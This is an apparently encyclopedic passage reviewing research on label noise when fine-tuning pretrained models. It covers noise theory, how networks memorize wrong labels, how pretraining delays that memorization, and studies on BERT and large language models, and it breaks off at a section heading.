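# Label noise in the fine-tuning of large pretrained models

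## What label noise is and how it harms training

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. The simplest model it affects is a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as news articles into topics. Both people and programs make mistakes when labelling the examples. Some crowdworkers answer at random or favour the first option in a list. Experts can mislabel hard cases, and a rule that tags text by keyword can fail when the keyword appears in an unexpected context. The noise rate is the fraction of labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites rates from 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets.

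Many models are now pretrained before they are trained on such a dataset. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe pretraining as optimizing a neural network before it is adapted to a particular task. A language model typically learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text, which nobody has to label because the answers are already in the text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset, and wrong labels can do harm at this stage. To build a topic classifier, for example, an engineer adds a new output layer to the pretrained network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit the labels.

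### How a wrong label acts on a network

For each input, a classifier outputs a probability for every class. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class. Suppose a classifier with four topics (world, sports, business and science) gives a sports article a 90% probability of being sports and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If the label is "sports", the loss is 0.11. If the label is wrongly "business", the loss is 3.40, about thirty times as much, even though the prediction is right. The formula treats wrong labels the same as correct ones, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over all labels, including the wrong ones.

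The loss on noisy training data is therefore a poor measure of the classifier's quality. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of correct predictions on correctly labeled examples that the network never trained on. Under label noise, test accuracy often rises and then falls, so two values matter: the peak accuracy reached during training and the final accuracy at its end.

### Random errors

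Researchers often deliberately corrupt the labels in a clean dataset so that they know which ones are wrong. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) describe the two standard methods in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*. Under uniform noise at rate ε, a label in a task with k classes stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the k − 1 wrong classes with probability ε/(k − 1). Under single-flip noise, which other papers call pair noise or pair-flip noise, all the mislabelled examples from a class get the same wrong label. For example, every mislabelled sports article might be labelled "business".

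A transition matrix T records either recipe. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example carries the noisy label j when its true label is i, so each row shows what happens to one true class. For the four topics, the rows contain these shares:

| Noise | Correct label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 40% | 60% | 13.3% for each of three classes |
| Uniform, 70% | 30% | 23.3% for each of three classes |
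| Uniform, 75% | 25% | 25% for each of three classes |
| Single-flip, 40% | 60% | 40% for one class |
| Single-flip, 50% | 50% | 50% for one class |

At 70% uniform noise, most labels are wrong, but "sports" is still the most common label among sports articles. A classifier that picks the most common label for each kind of article would therefore still be right every time.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that this holds for ambiguous inputs as well. Let p be the probability that an article with a given text truly belongs to some class, and q the probability that its noisy label names that class. Under uniform noise

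q = ε/(k − 1) + (1 − ε − ε/(k − 1)) · p.

With four classes and 40% noise, this becomes q = 0.133 + 0.467p. A larger p always gives a larger q, so the noise moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. The factor multiplying p falls to zero when ε reaches (k − 1)/k. For four classes that is 75% noise, where every example is equally likely to get any of the four labels, so the labels carry no information.

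Single-flip noise reaches its limit sooner because all the errors in a true class go to one wrong label. That label becomes as common as the correct one at a noise rate of 50%, however many classes the task has. The limit can be lower when an input doesn't clearly belong to one class. Suppose an article about a football club's finances is 55% likely to be sports and 45% likely to be business, and 40% of sports labels flip to "business" while 40% of business labels flip to "science". The noisy label is then "sports" with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% and "business" with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 49%, so "business" becomes the more likely label at a noise rate of only 40%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that only noise that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes preserves the best classifier for every possible distribution of the data.

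These results describe what a learner could achieve with unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the margin between the share of examples labeled correctly and the share given the most common wrong label also matters. In the four-class example, this margin falls from 46.7 percentage points at 40% uniform noise to 6.7 points at 70%. In the worst-case error bounds of Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, the number of examples required grows with the inverse square of the margin, so 70% noise requires about 49 times as many examples as 40%. Still, when they trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, accuracy held up well under uniform noise until the rate neared 90%, the theoretical limit for ten classes, and then dropped sharply.

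### Patterned errors

Uniform and single-flip noise are both random errors. Once the true class is known, nothing else about the example helps to predict whether its label is wrong. Many real mistakes do depend on the example's content, and papers call this feature-dependent or instance-dependent noise. The BERT study by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues includes news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá that were labelled by keyword rules, one of which assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. Such a rule would mislabel a report on a football match in Nairobi because the text names the city, which a network can also detect.

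A single transition matrix can't describe this pattern, because averaging the errors hides which articles are likely to be mislabeled. The theory therefore needs a separate matrix for each input, and the plurality condition has to hold for each input too. Where it fails, the best classifier for the noisy labels gives the wrong answer. For example, if most match reports from African capitals were labeled "Africa", that classifier would mislabel those reports, and more data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

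The overall noise rate does not reliably indicate how often an example's most likely noisy label differs from its most likely true label. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 40.2% were wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimated that the two most likely labels differed for at most about 4% of the images. They based this estimate on fitted models of the label probabilities and presented it as a conjecture.

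### Early learning and memorization

Random errors often leave the best classifier unchanged, so the damage must come from how the network is trained. Cross-entropy rewards memorizing the training labels, including the wrong ones. At 40% noise, a classifier that always outputs the true class matches only 60% of the training labels, while one that has memorized every label matches all of them. In the four-class example, a network that can identify each article's topic but cannot predict the individual errors minimizes its loss by assigning 60% probability to the true class and 13.3% to each other class. Its average loss is then 1.11, compared with 1.39 for assigning 25% to each class. A network that memorizes every label can push the loss towards zero.

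Memorization here means that the network outputs the wrong label given to a training example. Researchers usually measure it as the share of mislabelled examples on which this happens. Memorization tends to come late in training, often after an early-learning phase in which the network predicts the true label even for many mislabelled examples.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, used the gradient to explain why networks learn from correct labels before memorizing wrong ones. The pull that an example exerts on the network's output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, counting the labelled class as 1 and the rest as 0. Suppose 40 of 100 sports articles are mislabelled, and the network starts by giving every topic a probability of about 25%. The 60 correct labels each pull the sports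 probability up with strength 0.75, and the 40 wrong ones each pull it down with strength 0.25, for totals of 45 up and 10 down. Once the network gives these articles a 95% probability of sports, the total upward pull falls to 3 and the downward pull rises to 38.

Some of that late pressure only lowers the network's confidence about sports articles as a group. The rest makes the network learn details that distinguish one article from another. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier separating two clusters of points, the gradient eventually turns towards directions unrelated to the true boundary, and that in high dimensions these directions are numerous enough to fit every wrong label. Early learning therefore does not depend on anything specific to deep networks.

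A model that memorizes wrong labels for particular training examples often makes worse predictions on new ones, though in principle it need not. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argued in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* that a network with enough capacity to fit the noisy labels reproduces the transition matrix on new data, predicting class j for a true member of class i with probability T_ij. It would misclassify new sports articles, for example, at the same rates as the noise mislabeled sports articles in the training set. Its accuracy on true labels would then fall to one minus the noise rate.

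### A baseline without pretraining

A recent experiment shows the whole course in a network trained from scratch. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with two hidden layers and about 670,000 weights, on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They applied uniform noise at several rates, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and repeated each condition with ten random seeds. The averages were:

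| Noise rate | Mislabelled examples given their true label at epoch 5 | Epoch at which memorization reached 10% | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 11.0 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 12.0 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 10.3 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

With clean labels, the same network peaked at 98.6%, only about 12 points higher than when four in five labels were wrong. Accuracy with noisy labels peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization had properly begun. The network had memorized half of the wrong labels by around epochs 18 to 23 and at least 96% of them by the end. Final accuracy was close to one minus the noise rate, much as Chen and colleagues had predicted. At least up to 60% noise, nearly all the loss of accuracy came from training past the peak.

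Baygorrea and Gomes also found that noisy labels were enough to choose a stopping point near the peak. When they stopped according to accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples with equally noisy labels, the network scored only 0.3 points below the best epoch at 40% noise and 2.0 points below it at 80%. When they made every label wrong, which is beyond the 90% limit for ten classes, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from blind guessing, because the network had learned from the labels which digit each image was not.

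Single-flip noise can distort the usual measure of memorization, which is how often a network predicts the wrong labels it was trained on. At a noise rate of 40%, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled digits their wrong label after one epoch. But it was making the same mistake on correctly labelled digits, and Baygorrea and Gomes calculated that about 19% would have matched by chance. An early match between prediction and wrong label can therefore come from a general confusion of two classes, even if the network has memorized no individual example.

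The experiment covers one small architecture and artificial noise, though a second set of runs on images of clothing gave similar results under uniform noise. Networks do not always fit correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks from scratch on addition modulo 113 and found that they fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones. They saw the same early order on MNIST with a three-layer network. They used the entire training set for each step (full-batch training), whereas Baygorrea and Gomes updated the weights after every 256 images. Liu and Lu suggest that in full-batch training, each wrong label can affect the updates more than each correct one from the start. They also found that, among networks large enough to fit all the noise, the larger ones generalized better, so final test accuracy is often, but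 not always, one minus the noise rate.

A pretrained network may already represent sports and business articles differently before it sees any labels, which could help it reach peak accuracy sooner. It may also have far more capacity to memorize wrong labels after that peak. When Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on four-class news data with 40% uniform noise, its accuracy still rose to a peak and then fell as the model memorized the wrong labels. Pretraining therefore does not eliminate memorization, but it is unclear how much it changes the height of the peak, the time before the decline and the kinds of error that do the most harm, compared with training from scratch.

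## What pretraining contributes before fine-tuning starts

A pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and a new output layer turns the features into class probabilities. After good pretraining, the features of sports articles resemble one another and differ from those of business articles, even though nobody has labelled them. This grouping is the usual explanation for why wrong labels harm pretrained models less.

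### How grouping protects against wrong labels

When 40 of 100 sports articles are mislabelled, the 60 correct labels dominate early training, as described above. If pretraining has given these articles almost the same features, a small change to the output layer's weights moves all 100 predictions towards "sports". Fitting each wrong label then takes a large change to the weights, because they must amplify whatever small difference sets that article apart.

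The size of the effect can be calculated for an output layer trained with squared error and a penalty β on large weights. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix F of all training examples' features into independent directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how much the examples vary along it. The trained layer reproduces a share σ²/(σ² + β) of the part of the labels along each direction. With β = 0.01, it reproduces 99% of the part along a direction that separates two groups and has σ = 1, but 1% of the part along a direction that only separates articles within a group and has σ = 0.01.

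Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, turned this reasoning into a proof for one kind of pretraining. Contrastive learning uses no labels. It trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops, and dissimilar features to copies of different images. The proof assumes that each class consists of sub-classes, as fruit consists of apples, oranges and so on, and that two conditions hold:

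- Sub-classes are compact: any two altered copies from the same sub-class are about equally likely to come from one original image, within a factor of 1 + δ.
- Sub-classes are distinguishable: two copies from different sub-classes are far less likely to share an original, by a factor of at most ξ.

The proof also assumes that pretraining has reached the lowest possible value of its loss and that errors occur at random within each sub-class. F then has one large singular value per sub-class, and the remaining ones add up to only about √δ + ξ. When ξ is zero, a linear output layer predicts the true class of every training example, mislabelled ones included, as long as the noise rate stays below

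1/(1 + r·c),

minus a term that vanishes as δ does. Here r is the size of the largest sub-class divided by that of the smallest, and c is the largest share of any sub-class's errors that goes to a single wrong class. With ten classes and equal sub-classes, this gives the limits already familiar from unlimited data, 90% for uniform and 50% for single-flip noise, so ideal features would let a simple classifier reach them with a finite dataset. Unequal groups lower them. If the largest sub-class is twice the size of the smallest, they fall to 82% and 33%.

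The theorem covers only frozen features. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, and there the protection is weaker. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) had already studied a network with one hidden layer that starts from random weights and learns from tightly clustered inputs. They proved that gradient descent fits the correct labels while the weights are still close to their starting values, and must move them much further to fit the wrong ones. For two classes, the proof allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong if training stops early. Raw photographs and texts rarely form such tight clusters, but pretraining can create them.

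Xue and colleagues looked for the same effect in a pretrained ResNet-32, an image network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. Early in training, the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight, takes the place of F. Pretraining barely improved the match between the Jacobian's main directions and the true classes, but it greatly shrank the small singular values. As a result, the loss on mislabelled images fell much more slowly than in a network with random starting weights. For full fine-tuning, the theory therefore supports only a delay in memorization.

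### Experiments on image classifiers

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) ran an early comparison of pretrained and untrained starting weights under label noise in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They pretrained a convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with the pictures shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. They then fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, varying the share of labels replaced with random ones from 0 to 1. Some of the random labels were correct by chance. Pretraining cut the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error over that range, from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100.

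However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pretrained features, because the training schedules also differed. The pretrained networks trained for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and the networks without pretraining for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1. Networks memorize wrong labels late in training, so shorter training at a lower rate would have prevented some memorization even if the features had contributed nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues counted short training as one of the benefits of pretraining, which is reasonable in practice.

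Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, gave both networks the same 10 epochs of supervised training. They pretrained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on the CIFAR training images themselves, without labels, using a contrastive method called SimCLR. They then trained it on uniformly corrupted labels and repeated each run with five random seeds. Average test accuracy was:

| Noise rate | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
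|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 88.6% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 82.8% | 41.4% | 50.4% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 77.5% | 27.4% | 41.8% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 57.2% | 9.7% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of pretraining grew from 5 points with clean labels to 30 points at 80% noise. On CIFAR-100, it grew from 3 points to 14 at 60% noise and then fell to 13, though with Barlow Twins, another label-free method, it reached 21 points at 80% noise. Szczeinca and colleagues also extended supervised training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. The network trained from scratch took longer to reach its peak and then declined sharply. The pretrained network had a higher peak and declined more slowly, but it still eventually overfit.

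Fine-tuning from contrastive features can compete with methods designed for noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, Xue and colleagues reached 72.0% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, against 69.5% for the best specialized method without pretraining. At 20% noise, the specialized method was ahead, 90.6% to 88.8%. Ghosh and Lan (2021) reported a similar advantage for fine-tuning at high noise in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*.

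The choice of pretraining data matters too. Szczeinca and colleagues found that standard ImageNet weights did about as well as SimCLR at low noise rates but reached only 33.7% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. At 60% noise they still beat training from scratch by 74.0% to 59.5%, and they lost this advantage only at very high noise rates. The team measured how well the features grouped by class with the silhouette score, which is higher when examples lie close to their own class and far from others. After fine-tuning at 60% noise, the score was 0.076 from scratch, 0.134 with ImageNet weights and 0.265 with SimCLR. Accuracy followed the same order. But the ImageNet network came within 4 points of SimCLR's accuracy with about half its score, so the score, which was computed on a two-dimensional projection of the features, captures only part of what helps.

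All of these results concern random errors. If the mechanism is right, pretraining should protect less against patterned errors, because groups of similar examples can share the same wrong label and the network can fit them without learning individual exceptions. The human labels for CIFAR allow a rough check. At about 40% noise, a network trained from scratch scored nearly the same with human errors (72.7%) as with uniform ones (73.0%). Pretraining added 6 points with human errors and 10 with uniform ones. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 4 and 9 points. The runs with human labels had 50 epochs of pretraining instead of 100, but most of the benefit had appeared by epoch 50, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap.

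Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, used simulated raters to study patterned errors. They trained various models on part of a clean dataset and had them label the rest, so the mistakes fell mainly on hard images. These labels resembled human labels somewhat more closely than randomly flipped labels did. As the raters' error rate rose, networks pretrained on ImageNet lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained from scratch, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. Pretraining did not help on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope scans of lymph nodes. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between tissue scans and ImageNet's photographs, which fits the grouping explanation, since features learned from everyday objects may not separate healthy tissue from tumours.

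### Whether the model already knows the task

A pretrained model might instead resist wrong labels because it can already do the task, or because its pretraining data included the benchmark and its answers. Fine-tuning would then teach it only the output format, such as answering "sports" rather than writing a paragraph. Wrong labels can teach this format just as well as correct ones, since "business" is still in the right format when the correct answer is "sports".

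This can't account for most of the image results. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, the error figure was 14.5%, slightly lower than the 15.9% with all classes included. SimCLR uses no labels, and the output layer starts from random weights, so nothing connects a group of pictures with the class "dog" until fine-tuning begins.

Prior knowledge is a more serious possibility for language models. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), T5 models learned almost as much when their prompts had no task descriptions and, for classification, kept only the list of permitted answers. Even with such prompts and misleading examples, training raised a score for overlap with the reference answers from 22 to 46. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes models that learned to follow instructions from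 training on responses alone. The link between instructions and responses must have come largely from pretraining. In both cases, though, the models were trained on good responses, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of wrong answers.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) includes an experiment that reverses the labels on examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM were worse than the original models at adopting the reversed labels, so their existing associations competed with the labels in the prompt.

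A fine-tuning version of this test could distinguish between the two explanations. Randomly flipping 60% of the labels in a two-class sentiment task would make most labels in each group wrong. A model that learns the classes from the labels should then score below 50% accuracy, while one that learns only the format should score well above 50%. Comparing BERT with a randomly initialized copy would not distinguish between the explanations, because random initialization removes both the grouping and the knowledge.

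A second test would remove the model's prior knowledge of the classes while keeping features that group the examples. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) describes symbol tuning, in which neutral words such as "Foo" and "Bar" replace "positive" and "negative". Renaming the classes would not be enough here, since a model that can already recognize sentiment needs only a few correct labels to learn which word means which. But the engineer could take twenty news topics and randomly assign ten to "Foo" and ten to "Bar". The features would still separate the topics, but nothing in the pretraining data would reveal the assignment. If noise then reduced accuracy, relative to clean labels, much more than it does with natural classes, prior knowledge must have provided much of the protection. The test would need many examples of every topic, because the model has twenty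 assignments to learn. It would also need articles written after pretraining, to exclude memorized benchmarks.

### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

Errors in pretraining data also affect the features that fine-tuning starts from. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped uniformly. They did the same with 15 million captioned images, swapping captions between pairs. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for a range of new tasks.

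On 14 datasets whose training and test images came from the same distribution, networks pretrained with 5% or 10% noise did better on average than those pretrained on clean data, but higher noise rates hurt performance. When the test images differed in kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs, even 5% noise lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. On the pretraining task itself, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.2% at 5% noise and to 73.1% at 30%.

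Chen and colleagues attribute both effects to changes in the singular values of the features. Noise makes the largest value smaller relative to the others, so the features spread over more directions. Suppose four values make up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of their sum, and noise changes this to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The entropy of the shares, which measures how even they are, rises from 0.94 to 1.33. A moderate spread gives a linear classifier more distinctions to use, but at higher noise rates the additional directions increasingly encode the noise. The dominant direction, which they associate with transfer to new kinds of images, weakens as soon as noise is added. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Entropy also keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so it isn't enough to identify the best noise rate.

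The proposed remedy, NMTune, leaves the pretrained network frozen and passes its features through a small trainable two-layer network. The loss adds three terms to the usual cross-entropy. One keeps the new features close to the pretrained ones, another discourages different features from carrying the same information, and the last increases the share of the largest singular value. With NMTune, clean pretraining again gave the best results on tests within the same distribution for the ImageNet networks with artificial noise.

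The gains on publicly available models are harder to interpret. For a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion image–caption pairs from the web, NMTune raised average accuracy on shifted test images from 66.9% to 70.5%. With the additional layers but without the three terms, accuracy was 69.5%. No version of this model with clean pretraining data exists for comparison, so the improvement may have little to do with repairing damage from noise.

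Fine-tuning more of the weights also reduces the influence of pretraining noise. In the follow-up paper *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern of benefit and harm under full fine-tuning, with smaller differences. The differences were no longer prominent for ResNet-50, but a clear gap remained for a larger vision transformer.

Language models have so far shown less sensitivity, at least to gibberish. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million weights) on web text mixed with random tokens (word fragments). With 20% random tokens, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Linear classifiers on the frozen features averaged 71.3% over four text tasks, against 71.2% after clean pretraining. Their theoretical explanation assumes that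 gibberish never overlaps with real text, so a model can fit one with little effect on its predictions for the other. A wrong label on an ordinary photograph is different, because the network also has to classify similar photographs whose labels are correct.

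## The order in which fine-tuned transformers learn correct and wrong labels

If pretraining delays memorization, a model should go through a period of fine-tuning when it has learned the task but not yet the wrong labels. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) found such a period in BERT, as they report in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model for named-entity recognition, which means labelling each word in a sentence as part of the name of a person, a place, an organization or something else, or as part of no name. They used CoNLL03, a standard dataset of labelled news text, and JNLPBA, a biomedical dataset, and randomly permuted up to 50% of the training labels. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported names that are right) and recall (the share of true names that the model finds).

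### Fitting, settling and memorization

Training BERT on CoNLL03 went through three phases. During fitting, F1 rose quickly on both the training and validation data. During settling, both scores stayed almost flat. In the third and fourth epochs, BERT stopped getting new training examples right at every noise level. During memorization, the training score rose again as BERT fitted the wrong labels, and the validation score fell.

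BERT had learned the task almost completely by the settling phase. With 30% noise, its validation score in that phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. It also gave mislabelled words their wrong label less often than random guessing would, because it kept predicting the true class. Once memorization began, the share of wrong labels that BERT reproduced rose in steps. Tänzer and colleagues infer from this that BERT found no pattern in the errors and fitted them one by one through repetition.

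The plateau was shorter at higher noise rates. An engineer with a very noisy dataset therefore has less room for error in choosing when to stop training, and stopping late also does the most harm on such datasets.

While the plateau lasts, wrong labels can be identified by their high loss. Tänzer and colleagues recorded the loss of every training example after four epochs and used k-means clustering to split the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group. Treating the high-loss group as mislabelled gave an F1 score above 90% in every experiment, from 94.0% at 10% noise to 97.9% at 50%. The score was higher at 50% noise because there were more wrong labels to find, so false alarms made up a smaller share of the flagged examples. The detector itself did not really improve, since the precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the correct labels at both rates.

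They also counted how often a model forgot examples it had learned. An example counts as forgotten if the model classifies it correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. The table shows the share of learned examples that each model forgot at least once. The bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions.

| Dataset | bi-LSTM | BERT without pretraining | Pretrained BERT |
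|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 78.2% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| JNLPBA | 98.8% | 26.0% | 16.9% |

Pretraining made BERT forget less, but it accounted for less than half of the gap between the bi-LSTM and pretrained BERT. Label noise made BERT forget more. Separate counts in an appendix to *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* show that the share of examples pretrained BERT forgot on CoNLL03 rose from 1.2% with clean labels to 14.4% at 30% noise. The example BERT forgot most often was a sentence from the original data, cut off after "at The", in which the annotators had labelled "The" as part of a place name.

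### How much of this comes from pretraining

A randomly initialized copy of BERT had no settling phase. Its accuracy on the wrong labels rose continuously, and its overall performance was lower. Since the architecture was the same, the settling phase must depend on pretraining.

Pretraining alone does not guarantee a plateau, however. Tänzer and colleagues took a ResNeXt image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and it began to memorize wrong labels immediately. The network differed from BERT in architecture, data and pretraining task, and they trained it with the settings chosen for BERT, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Pretraining can still help image networks in other ways, as the SimCLR results above show.

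RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later relatives of BERT, went through the same three phases. RoBERTa was the most robust to label noise, even though DeBERTa scores higher on standard benchmarks, so a better language model isn't necessarily more robust.

### The cost for rare classes

BERT is also slow to learn correct labels when it sees few examples of them. Tänzer and colleagues removed most sentences containing place names from CoNLL03 and varied how many remained. BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted the class at all on new text, and its score levelled off at around 100 examples. On JNLPBA, the minimum was close to 50. With fewer examples, the validation score dropped while the training score stayed about the same, so BERT could reproduce the rare labels it had seen without recognizing new members of the class.

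A likely reason is that a few correct labels for a rare class resemble noise. If 20 city names are labeled "place" and thousands of similar capitalized words have other labels, the gradient from the majority dominates, just as it does when 20 labels are wrong. A noise detector based on high loss could therefore also discard correct examples of rare classes.

Tänzer and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the output layer. Their model, ProtoBERT, averages the features of each class's training examples and assigns a new word to the class with the nearest average. When the training data had 15 sentences containing place names, it outscored BERT by 40 F1 points on that class. On the full CoNLL03 dataset, ProtoBERT scored 89.9 and BERT 89.4.

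### Larger models and shorter training

Engineers often fine-tune today's language models for only one to three epochs. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) suggests that so little training can be enough because a pretrained model starts close to its target and errors accumulate the longer training runs. On BERT's schedule, such a run would end before memorization began. But the number of epochs is not a reliable measure of how far memorization has progressed. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems at several learning rates. At the lowest rate, its accuracy on the training problems was still below 70% after ten epochs, while at higher rates it memorized them much faster.

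Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, tested more directly whether larger models separate correct from wrong labels. They corrupted 5% to 15% of the training data for two programming tasks, summarizing code and classifying the purpose of a code change, and tracked the loss on clean and corrupted examples across epochs. The losses separated in CodeBERT (0.12 billion weights), CodeT5+ (0.22 billion) and CodeLlama (7 billion). They separated less in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are about the same size as CodeLlama, so size alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also trained the three larger models with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the frozen network, but updated all the weights in the smaller ones.

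Final accuracies also vary widely between models. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), three models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative with 40% of the labels flipped. A model that reproduced this noise on new reviews would score 60%. Qwen2-0.5B scored 57.7%, GPT-2 75.5% and Llama-2-7B 85.1%, compared with 91% to 94% after training on clean labels. Qwen2's score is close to what we'd expect from complete memorization, but without measurements during training we can't tell whether it was more accurate earlier. Experiments on arithmetic have produced conflicting results. The models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) first gave correct sums even for training examples with wrong answers, while Liu and Lu's models learned the wrong answers slightly earlier than the correct ones.

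Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied a close parallel, the learning of new facts, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if the original model never produced the answer in repeated attempts. All the training answers were true, but an unknown fact resembles a random error in that the model cannot predict it from what it has already learned. The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but clearly improved it after 50 epochs. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at its early stopping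 point to 25.8% after 50 epochs, while that of a model trained on facts the original model sometimes recalled barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

### Solving a problem before copying its solution

In reasoning tasks, a model can reach the right answer through different steps from those in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, used this to distinguish solving a problem from copying its training solution. They fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems. Most runs on the full datasets lasted one, three or six epochs.

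They measured copying by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of the reference solution. A training problem counts as memorized once the perplexity of its solution falls to a threshold. The problem's pre-memorization accuracy is the highest share of correct answers the model reached on it before that point, or the model's current accuracy on it if that is lower. For example, a model might solve a problem in its own words in 70% of attempts after the second epoch, then in 100% after the third by reciting the reference solution. The pre-memorization accuracy is then 70%.

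Averaged over the training set, this number closely matched accuracy on new problems, accounting for 88% to 97% of the variation in test accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, because several models came close to 100% on the training problems but differed widely on the test. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best match, so some of the agreement results from that choice. However, a threshold set on one to three runs also worked well for the other runs.

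The order differed from problem to problem. On some, the model first found correct solutions of its own and later switched to the reference solution, while on others it went straight from wrong answers to copying the reference. Kang and colleagues then made the models begin their answers to training problems with a neutral phrase such as "First" or "We know that". Accuracy fell from nearly perfect, and it fell most on the problems with low pre-memorization accuracy, which suggests that the models could recite those solutions but not derive them.

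None of the training solutions were deliberately wrong, so this is only indirect evidence about label noise, but it suggests that early learning protects some examples from wrong labels more than others. If a model memorizes the solution to a hard problem before it can solve the problem itself, it has no correct answer of its own to compete with a wrong label.

### Recalling text and memorizing a wrong label

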